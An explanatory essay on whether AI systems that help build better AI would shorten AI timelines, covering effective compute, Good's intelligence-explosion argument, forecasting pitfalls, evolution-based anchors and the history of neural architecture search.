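# Would AI Systems That Help Build Better AI Shorten AI Timelines?

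## What is the feedback loop, and what would it mean for it to shorten timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do all the work of AI research without human help. A simple way to make one is to measure how fast AI has improved and extend the trend. But AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems, which complicates this method. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, which was not true a year earlier. Better AI may therefore speed up AI research, which would then produce better AI sooner. If this feedback loop is strong, milestones could arrive earlier than the extended trend predicts. People disagree about how much earlier, partly because they use the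 same few words for different things.

### How AI models improve

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the network on large amounts of text or other data, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Developers can build better models by using more computation in training, finding better algorithms, or supplying more and better data.

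Computation is the easiest of these to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method matches an old model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models in pretraining (the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text), to 10-fold a year for the whole process. The study that gave the lowest figure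 estimated a gain of 2.5-fold a year for models at the largest scale, so any single rate of algorithmic progress is a simplification.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times the computation and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold, and the model should be about as good as one trained with twelve times the computation using the old methods. Data is harder to include in this product, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input.

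AI companies use much more of their research computing power to test ideas than to train final models. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments. The computing power that a laboratory uses to test ideas is its experiment compute. It matters for the feedback loop because an AI system with a promising idea usually still has to test it on the same scarce chips as everyone else.

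These inputs produce capability, which is harder to measure than any of them. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but good models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, and researchers can then no longer use it to compare them. The research organisation Epoch AI so combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a gain of roughly 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Another common measure, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Both measures have known flaws.

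### The loop, link by link

Suppose a company's researchers use its AI model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and so find algorithmic improvements sooner than they would have without it. These improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, so the company can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The new model then takes on more research tasks, or does the old ones better, and the next improvement comes sooner still.

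OpenAI described an example of this in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company wrote that its Codex tools were speeding up the research behind Codex itself, and that many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs fundamentally different from what they had been two months earlier (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, 2026).

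Any link in the loop may be weak. A model can get better at conversation or medicine without getting better at AI research, and research can go faster but find smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links to get the strength of the loop, so if one link is close to zero, the loop is too, even if the other links are strong.

Besides improving software, AI systems can advance AI by helping to design better chips. More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this financial route is clearly already operating within individual companies. But it is slow, because new chips and factories take years. Researchers can use a better model almost immediately, which is why Chan and colleagues, like most of the debate, focus on software.

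Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and that feedback loop has not led to runaway progress. Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs because it could replace people on a growing share of research tasks, so each advance in software would speed up a growing share of the research that leads to the next one.

### Good's argument and "recursive self-improvement"

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He argued that the first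 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The forecast failed, but that counts little against the argument, which doesn't depend on the date. Its weak point is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small or slow, and the next one may be harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better, the successor manages a gain of 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better machine, as Good required, but the total gain never passes 20 points. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms,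 arguing that the explosion need not happen if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to building the next ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2001, the year of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, explained what was supposed to be special about the process. Suppose an AI system is given the ordinary problem of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

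Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns an investor $300 over thirty years if they spend the interest, and more than $1,600 if they use it to buy more bonds at the same rate. Yudkowsky did not think equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI, but he used the comparison to show why past trends might be a poor guide: "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." He expected a leap in capability within weeks or hours, though the same essay allows that a particular system might improve itself a little and then stop.

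Writers still use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains die out or grow explosively. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in Ord's sense but may never happen in Anthropic's. These two claims don't contradict each other, though they can easily seem to in an argument.

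### Four claims that people run together

It helps to split the subject into four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

The weakest claim is that there is a feedback loop, meaning that some of a system's output returns to it as input. This is true of AI and of many other technologies. A feedback loop may produce only a single improvement, as in one of Yudkowsky's examples. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. An optimising compiler can process its own code, after which it runs perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

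Full automation of research is a stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" to mean the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation also doesn't determine how fast research progresses. If a laboratory replaced a thousand researchers with a thousand AI systems of the same skill, speed and cost, its research would continue at the same pace. The reason to expect faster progress is that a company can run many copies of an AI system. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies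 employ now.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs are held fixed. A company whose progress speeds up while it doubles its staff and triples its chips every year has not shown this, because the extra people and chips may explain the speedup. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it down. In principle, this could start before full automation, and it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are quite likely, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the parts it cannot speed up limit overall progress.

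An intelligence explosion is the most dramatic of the four, and its definitions vary. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property some equations have. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Such a curve may describe part of the path well and then fail as real limits take effect. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in finite time.

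A report that AI writes most of a company's code is therefore good evidence for a feedback loop, some evidence that full automation is getting closer, and little evidence about the other two.

### An earlier milestone or a faster takeoff

Even a strong feedback loop brings a milestone forward only if the AI help starts before the milestone is reached. Suppose a milestone needs 12 units of progress and research produces 2 units a year, so the milestone is 6 years away. If AI help doubles the pace after year 2, research has already covered 4 units, the remaining 8 take two years at 4 units a year, and the milestone arrives in year 4. If the help begins only when the milestone arrives, the date is still year 6. The help then speeds up only the progress after the milestone, in the period that forecasters call takeoff.

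The table adds a second milestone at 24 units, and a case in which the help starts late.

| When AI help doubles the pace | First milestone (12 units) | Second milestone (24 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 6 | Year 12 |
| After year 2 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
| After year 5 | Year 5.5 | Year 8.5 |
| At the first milestone | Year 6 | Year 9 |

In the last row, the loop leaves the date of the first milestone unchanged and brings the second forward by three years. So whether the loop shortens timelines depends on the milestone. If the milestone is the full automation of AI research, only earlier, partial automation can bring it forward. If it is a more distant one, such as AI that outperforms people at every task, full automation may come first, and the whole takeoff then helps bring the milestone forward. Two forecasters who agree about every mechanism can therefore give opposite answers if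 they have different milestones in mind.

Timing also limits how much time a speed-up can save. Help that begins after year 5 can bring the first milestone forward by at most one year. If it made research ten times faster, the milestone would arrive at year 5.1, saving 0.9 years, compared with the two years saved by doubling the speed of research after year 2.

The doubling in this example applies to overall progress, which is a strong assumption. Companies more often report labour uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful work of a researcher or engineer. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent programming and 60 spent waiting for experiments to run. A tool that makes programming four times faster shortens the project to 70 days. The labour uplift in programming is 4, but the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

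### Counting the loop twice

AI systems began helping to build better AI gradually, so the trend that a forecast extends may already include some of the feedback loop's effect. Adding the loop to the forecast could then count that effect twice.

Suppose the 2 units a year in the example come from recent years, when AI tools were already making research 25% faster. Without the tools, the pace would have been 1.6 units a year. A forecaster who extends the trend at 2 units a year implicitly assumes that the tools will keep helping as much as they do now. If the forecaster then reads that AI makes research 25% faster and raises the pace to 2.5 units, the forecast drops from 6 years to 4.8, but this counts the same help twice. Only an increase in this help justifies a faster pace than the trend. To double the pace to 4 units a year, the tools would have to make research 2.5 times as fast as it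 would be without AI.

A forecaster using Anthropic's figures could easily count the effect of AI help twice. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete reliably used to double every seven months, and more recently has doubled about every four. The share of Anthropic's code written by its model Claude rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In early 2026 the best Claude model could manage tasks of about 12 hours. Reaching tasks that take a person a working month, about 170 hours, requires nearly four more doublings, which would take about 27 months at the older pace and 15 at the newer one. If AI help caused the speedup, the 15-month estimate already includes much of the feedback loop's effect. Halving that estimate to account for AI research automation would then assume that AI help will grow enough to double the pace a second time, which may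 be right but needs its own evidence. The two trends also don't establish that AI help caused the speedup, since the leading companies were quickly adding staff and chips over those years.

A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake of seeing a steady trend and concluding that the feedback loop had no effect. Past trends depended on rapid growth in chips and staff, and Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power and capital may slow the growth of computing. More help from AI might then only make up for that slowdown, so that progress would continue at its old rate with AI contributing a larger share of it.

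Any figure for how much the loop shortens a timeline therefore needs a baseline. In the example, with AI help constant at 25%, the milestone is 6 years away, as the trend predicts, so the loop saves no time compared with the trend. Without AI tools, 12 units at 1.6 a year would take 7.5 years, so the loop saves a year and a half compared with having no AI tools.

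## Why did biological evolution have no such loop?

Natural selection took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that this pace is a misleading guide to how fast AI will improve, because the minds that evolution produced did nothing to speed evolution up. That is nearly right about genes, but much weaker as a claim about the past in general, since human culture has worked as a feedback loop for thousands of years.

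### Natural selection as a search

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, selection and inheritance. Copying errors in genes (mutations) and the mixing of parents' genes make animals differ slightly. Some differences help an animal survive and reproduce, and these become more common because its offspring inherit its genes. Over many generations, this amounts to an undirected search for designs that reproduce well.

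Population genetics gives a rough speed for evolution's search. Suppose a mutation has a fitness advantage *s*, meaning that its carriers leave on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one left by non-carriers. In a population of *N*, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. Since the chance of spreading is only 6%, the mutation would have to arise about seventeen times, on average, before it spread.

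Complicated organs take even longer to evolve because some improvements depend on others. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, selection barely favours B until A is common. Ten improvements that each depend on the one before would take about 190,000 years at the rate above, not counting the wait for each mutation to appear. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

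### The missing link

Suppose a mutation makes an animal cleverer. It finds more food and leaves more offspring, and the gene spreads. AI researchers would then use the better mind to design its successor, but biology has no such step. The clever animal doesn't know it has genes and can't choose which mutations its offspring will carry, and most of what it learns dies with it. The next mutation is as random as the last and takes hundreds more generations to spread.

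The formula for spreading time doesn't include intelligence. Intelligence could matter indirectly, by letting more animals live on the same land, but the effect is modest. A population ten times larger produces ten times as many mutations, but each takes longer to spread (921 generations instead of 768). In a 2008 exchange of essays with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution's search would speed up only with the logarithm of population.

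Yudkowsky illustrated the point with *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of life but have never seen an intelligence. Judging from evolution's record, the Skeptic supposes that brains might design things 50% faster than natural selection does. The Believer says a thousand times faster, and predicts that brains will one day design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. Both guesses are far too low. The dialogue is a good warning against extrapolating from a long record after a new kind of search arrives. But it gives no reason to think AI will be such a case, and Yudkowsky accepted in the comments that it was a surface analogy: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

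A more ambitious argument uses the pace of human evolution to judge how hard it is to improve a mind. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better, so an AI that could also improve its own method of search should progress faster than evolution did. This inference has problems, several of which Yudkowsky raises. Selection probably shifted heavily towards brains during that period, so similar spans of time may have involved very different amounts of selection. Competition for mates may also have rewarded small gains in cleverness disproportionately. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation spreads only if it brings a fair advantage, which limits how far the gains can have shrunk. That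 constraint is sensible, but a trend across a handful of fossil species is weak evidence for a claim about software.

### Partial loops in biology

Evolution has sometimes changed how evolution works, and these cases test the claim that the link is missing.

The simplest way evolution can change its own workings is through the mutation rate. Some genes control how accurately a cell copies and repairs its DNA, so selection can alter the supply of variation. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, three of twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates within the first 10,000 generations. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread when it is inherited together with a helpful mutation. However, most mutations are harmful, which limits how high the rate can usefully go, and the extra mutations still arise regardless of whether they help the organism.

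In an asexual species, two helpful mutations that arise in different lineages compete, and one lineage has to acquire both itself. Sexual reproduction can combine them in one descendant. Yudkowsky treats this as the standard example of a change to the search process itself, and expects that it raised both the speed of adaptation and the amount of genetic information a species could maintain. But sex shuffles genes regardless of which combinations would work, and it breaks up good combinations as well as making them.

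Biologists call a species' capacity to produce useful variation its "evolvability". A body built from fairly separate modules is more evolvable than one in which every change disturbs everything else. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes but build them with the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. An early design can therefore make many later ones easier to reach, which is close to a loop. But selection cannot favour a gene for what it will make possible a thousand generations later. As Yudkowsky told Hanson, a change that increases evolvability must also help its carriers within the next generation or two, or it goes extinct, so gains in evolvability are mostly lucky side effects.

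In the Baldwin effect, learning speeds up genetic search. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this in 1987 with organisms that had twenty genetic switches. Only one of the roughly million possible settings was useful, so ordinary selection had no partial successes to build on. When they left some switches open for each organism to set by trial and error during its life, organisms whose genes were already nearly right found the answer sooner and left more offspring, and the population closed in on the solution. This is an exception to the claim that a better brain leaves genetic search as slow as before, but a narrow one, because learning only helps evolution towards behaviour that the animal can already find for itself. Learning can also slow genetic change, since an animal that learns to compensate for a poor gene weakens selection against it.

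Human ancestors may have had a stronger loop of this kind. Once people competed mainly by outwitting one another, each gain in intelligence made further gains more valuable, which Yudkowsky accepts could have produced positive feedback. This would have strengthened selection for intelligence, but one mutation would still have had to spread before selection could favour the next. That may be why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ.

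Culture can change genes too. Keeping cattle gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, and as that ability spread, keeping cattle became more worthwhile. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 study by John Hawks and colleagues, which found that human genetic change may have become a hundred times faster since farming began. Much of that change probably involved milk, wheat and skin colour, though, and even evolution at this speed takes thousands of years.

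An AI system that could redesign itself would differ from all of these. It could examine its own code, work out which change might help, test the change on a copy, and discard the copy if the change failed. No gene, and no animal before humans, could examine its own DNA.

### Human culture as a feedback loop

People were getting better at making improvements long before anyone built a computer. Language let a discovery survive the person who made it, and writing let strangers build on it. Better farming fed more people, some of whom had time to specialise and found further improvements.

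The economist Michael Kremer modeled part of this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has about the same chance of inventing something and that anyone can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large finds ideas twice as fast. He also assumed that for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250.

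The historical estimates fit this surprisingly well. In Kremer's figures, the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, doubling about every 1,850 years. Between 1900 and 1990 it doubled about every 53 years. Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order of size. The people of tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, had died out.

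Ancient population figures are rough guesses, and the same history can also fit Hanson's description of a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. But either way, growth sped up enormously while the human brain stayed about the same. Human history therefore had a feedback loop, which lacked only the part in which the thinkers redesign their own brains.

The cultural loop ran for millennia even though one step was very slow, since a new inventor takes about twenty years to raise. The loop weakened from the 1960s, when world population growth slowed because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Better technology then stopped producing more inventors at the old rate. An AI company can copy a trained model in minutes if it has the chips to run the copies. That removes the slowest step in Kremer's loop, but it makes the supply of chips matter as the supply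 of food once did.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson found that history did not fit Yudkowsky's emphasis on changes to the search process. If such changes matter most, the arrival of human culture should be among the largest accelerations on record, followed by cells, sex, writing and science, with everything else well behind. But of five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two changed how evolution searches. In human history, farming and industry each raised the growth rate about as much as the appearance of humans did. Hanson also doubted that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers. He thought it more likely that people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place.

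Yudkowsky answered that these records measure the wrong thing. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, but the land may then support fewer wolves, so a count of wolves would miss the improvement. He also denied claiming that only changes to the search process have large effects. Brains became far more sophisticated before humans evolved, without changing natural selection.

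Before Yudkowsky gave these answers, Hanson had asked why anyone should expect a future change to the search process to cause an acceleration if past accelerations don't line up with such changes. Hanson has the stronger argument on the historical evidence, because a theory that makes no checkable prediction about past growth can't be used to estimate the rate of future growth. AI research may still have a link that genetic evolution lacks, but we can't tell from history how much difference that link makes. Hanson also made a point that applies more directly to AI, which is that a system may be able to change its own design without having the wisdom to change it usefully. A person with the tools to rewire their own brain, for example, would mostly do damage.

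### The evolution anchor

AI forecasts also use estimates of evolution's total computation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model with 2020 methods. Such a model is roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times faster. Cotra compared the task with six quantities from biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans. It serves as a high estimate because engineers should not need more computation than blind search used to find intelligence.

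*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's derivation. Most animals in our evolutionary past were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode, a microscopic worm, as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) a second, or about 10,000 per worm. A billion years is about 10¹⁶ seconds, rounding down, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

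Cotra gave this figure much less weight than estimates based on neural networks about as powerful as the human brain. The medians of those estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. At the recent growth rates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. If that continues, each factor of ten in the requirement adds about a year, so lowering it from 10⁴¹ to 10³¹ would bring the date forward by almost a decade. If the growth of computing slows, each factor of ten would add more time.

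The figure of 10⁴¹ is probably too high, partly because evolution had no loop. Natural selection was also wasteful in ways that an engineer could avoid without help from AI. Shulman and Bostrom list several. Much of the selection was for things other than intelligence, as in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so animals often did better without more of it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and saw no good way to tell which.

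The feedback loop could further reduce the computation required, but only for the part of the search that remains once AI systems are good enough at research to help. Human researchers have already searched far more efficiently than evolution did. They built models that now write most of the code at leading AI companies, and every training run so far has used many orders of magnitude fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. These models may not meet Cotra's definition of transformative, but given what they can do, it seems unlikely that the remaining progress will require anywhere near as much computation as evolution used.

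Some critics think the figure is too low. Sempere is concerned that it counts only the animals' brains and leaves out the world they lived in, which a computer would have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects such criticisms. One critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ operations, and another estimates 10⁴⁵, based on thermodynamics. The higher estimate relies on the assumption that an AI must learn in a perfect copy of nature. That seems unlikely, since AI systems already learn from text, games and mathematics, where the environment takes little computation.

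### The problem of the lucky planet

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that every civilisation that wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there. So we may learn nothing about the difficulty from the fact that humans exist. If Earth was that lucky, repeating evolution on a computer could mean simulating a vast number of planets, and 10⁴¹ would no longer be a high estimate. For this reason, one of the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected would raise the estimate by up to a factor of a million.

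How much to worry depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This supports the view that observers evolve easily so strongly that almost no evidence could outweigh it, and many people distrust the assumption for that reason. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if chosen at random from all observers, and the details of Earth's history then matter.

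The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on separate branches. Luck in the human lineage cannot explain why these other branches developed similar abilities. But the octopus's kind of intelligence might not scale up to the human kind, and all these animals inherited neurons from one ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke.

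If evolution on Earth passed several very improbable steps, they should be spread across the planet's history. Similarly, if many people each have one hour to pick five locks, some of which would normally take far longer, the few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each hard lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one very improbable evolutionary step is likely in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Any others probably came much earlier, perhaps in the origin of cells or neurons, which AI developers don't have to repeat. The lucky-planet problem is therefore a good reason to distrust 10⁴¹ as a ceiling, but it gives little reason to expect AI progress to stall just short of human ability.

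### Whether brains and networks are comparable at all

A more basic objection is that the anchor counts the wrong activity. Most of what a worm's neurons do is keep the worm alive, and almost none of that computation reaches the next generation, which inherits the worm's genes but not its memories. When engineers train a neural network, each round of computation goes towards adjusting the network's numbers to reduce its errors. An operation in a training run therefore contributes much more to the search for a better mind than an operation in a worm's neurons.

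It isn't clear which biological process AI training resembles. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer process, such as reproductive success, that shapes a fast inner one, such as learning in a brain. Training a neural network resembles both in some ways. Cotra notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, which is far slower than a child learns but much faster than evolution. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky, who rejected Cotra's method, thought the right comparison lay somewhere between childhood learning and evolution. That range is too wide to give a date.

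The conversion from neurons to arithmetic is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom cite models of a single neuron that need from about one operation a second to about ten billion, depending on how much biological detail matters. Their estimate for repeating evolution in a single year ran from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, though multiplying their inputs gives about 10³⁴ for the low end. A ten-billion-fold difference in the computation needed per neuron would move a forecast by about ten years at the recent growth rate of effective compute, so the evolution anchor is too imprecise to settle whether automating AI research saves two years or five.

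## How can machine learning systems improve machine learning?

Researchers were using programs to design neural networks years before language models could write useful code. Some of those programs found better networks than people had designed, but no runaway loop followed. As with natural selection, the results of the search didn't improve the search itself, since a better image classifier can't design its successor. Language models can help design theirs, so a search guided by a language model could in principle improve the model that guides it.

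### Searching for a network's structure

A neural network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. In neural architecture search, a program chooses the architecture. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a program into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program can choose from. The search method picks which of them to try. The evaluation method scores each candidate, usually by training it and measuring its accuracy on examples not used in training.

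The modern work began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). Their program designed neural networks to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. These networks detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. For each layer, the program chose the filters' height, width and number from four options each. That makes 64 combinations per layer, or about 10²⁷ for a 15-layer network, before counting the ways to connect the layers.

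A second, much smaller network, the controller, made these choices one at a time. The program built and trained the network the controller specified, then tested it on 5,000 held-back images. It then adjusted the controller so that choices leading to high accuracy became more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Zoph and Le ran this on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once and trained 12,800 networks. After they widened the best one by hand, it misclassified 3.65% of the test images. The best earlier hand-made network of a similar design misclassified 3.74%, though another hand-made network misclassified only 3.46%. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the work took two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days.

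Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with artificial evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, made a random change to the copy, trained it and added it to the population. Then it removed the oldest network, whatever its accuracy, which kept the search from settling too early on one good design. After 20,000 networks, or about a week on 450 GPUs, the researchers enlarged the best design. The enlarged network set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Earlier evolved networks had been less accurate than hand-designed ones. But the program designed only small modules called cells, and the researchers decided how to stack the cells and how large to make them.

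Nearly all of this computation went into training thousands of networks that were then thrown away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan et al., 2018) introduced a method, ENAS, that avoids most of it by treating every candidate as part of one large network. The candidates share the large network's trained parameters, so the program can score a new one without training it from scratch. ENAS ran on a single GPU in less than 16 hours, using less than a thousandth of the computation the original approach needed.

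*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) starts with a weighted mixture of all the possible operations at each position in a cell, rather than picking candidates one by one. The weights are continuous, so the method that trains the network can adjust them too. The program alternates between improving the network on training data and improving the mixture on held-out data, then keeps the operations with the largest weights.

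The table compares these searches on CIFAR-10. Most of the figures come from Liu and colleagues, and the last row is from Li and Talwalkar.

| Search | Method | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a network designed by people) | Human judgement | – | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | about 11,000 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and others' follow-up, 2018 | Reinforcement learning on cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
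| Real and colleagues | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Pham and colleagues (ENAS) | Shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| Liu and colleagues (DARTS) | Gradual mixture | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search, 24 networks | Chance | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | Chance | 9 | 2.85% |

The networks from the third row down were also trained with cutout, which hides a random patch of each image. Part of their lead over the hand-designed network therefore comes from cutout rather than architecture.

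### The check against random search

The bottom row of the table was a problem for the field. Earlier researchers had compared their methods with random search, but had tested very few random networks. Liu and colleagues tested 24 for CIFAR-10 and only 8 for Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. In their random search, Li and Talwalkar stopped training unpromising networks early and spent the time on others. On Penn Treebank, they tried more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days, about as much computing time as DARTS used.

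The result was a perplexity of 56.4 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The published figure for ENAS was 56.3, but Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it. DARTS did better, at 55.7. Random search combined with shared weights then reached 55.5, but when Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole search from different random starting points, they got 56.5, so luck in a single run could matter more than the choice of method. A network designed by people beat all of them, with 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences, and none gave enough material to reproduce its search exactly.

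Search methods sometimes helped. Zoph and Le's controller beat random search in their own comparison, and evolution beat it in Real and colleagues' experiments. But if random search comes this close to matching them, most of the useful knowledge must be in the search space, which people had filled with components they already knew to work. Liu and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their random baseline.

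DARTS needed little enough compute for many groups to build on it, but it sometimes produced poor networks, and papers such as *Λ-DARTS* (2022) were still proposing fixes for this "performance collapse" four years later. Other researchers adapted architecture search to design networks for particular hardware. Human researchers designed the Transformer, the main architecture of today's language models.

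### Searches with fewer human choices

In one response, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the program less help, having it search for whole learning algorithms starting from empty programs. It built them from 65 operations, mostly school-level mathematics such as adding and multiplying, with none specific to machine learning. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from errors. An evolutionary search changed the instructions at random and repeatedly copied the better programs.

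Random search fails in this space because good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a trivial task. Evolutionary search nevertheless found small neural networks that learned by the standard method, and later added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging a network's successive weights. Real and colleagues made the search feasible by using tiny tasks and testing thousands of programs a second on each processor core. AutoML-Zero showed that a search can work without components designed by experts, though it mostly rediscovered known methods.

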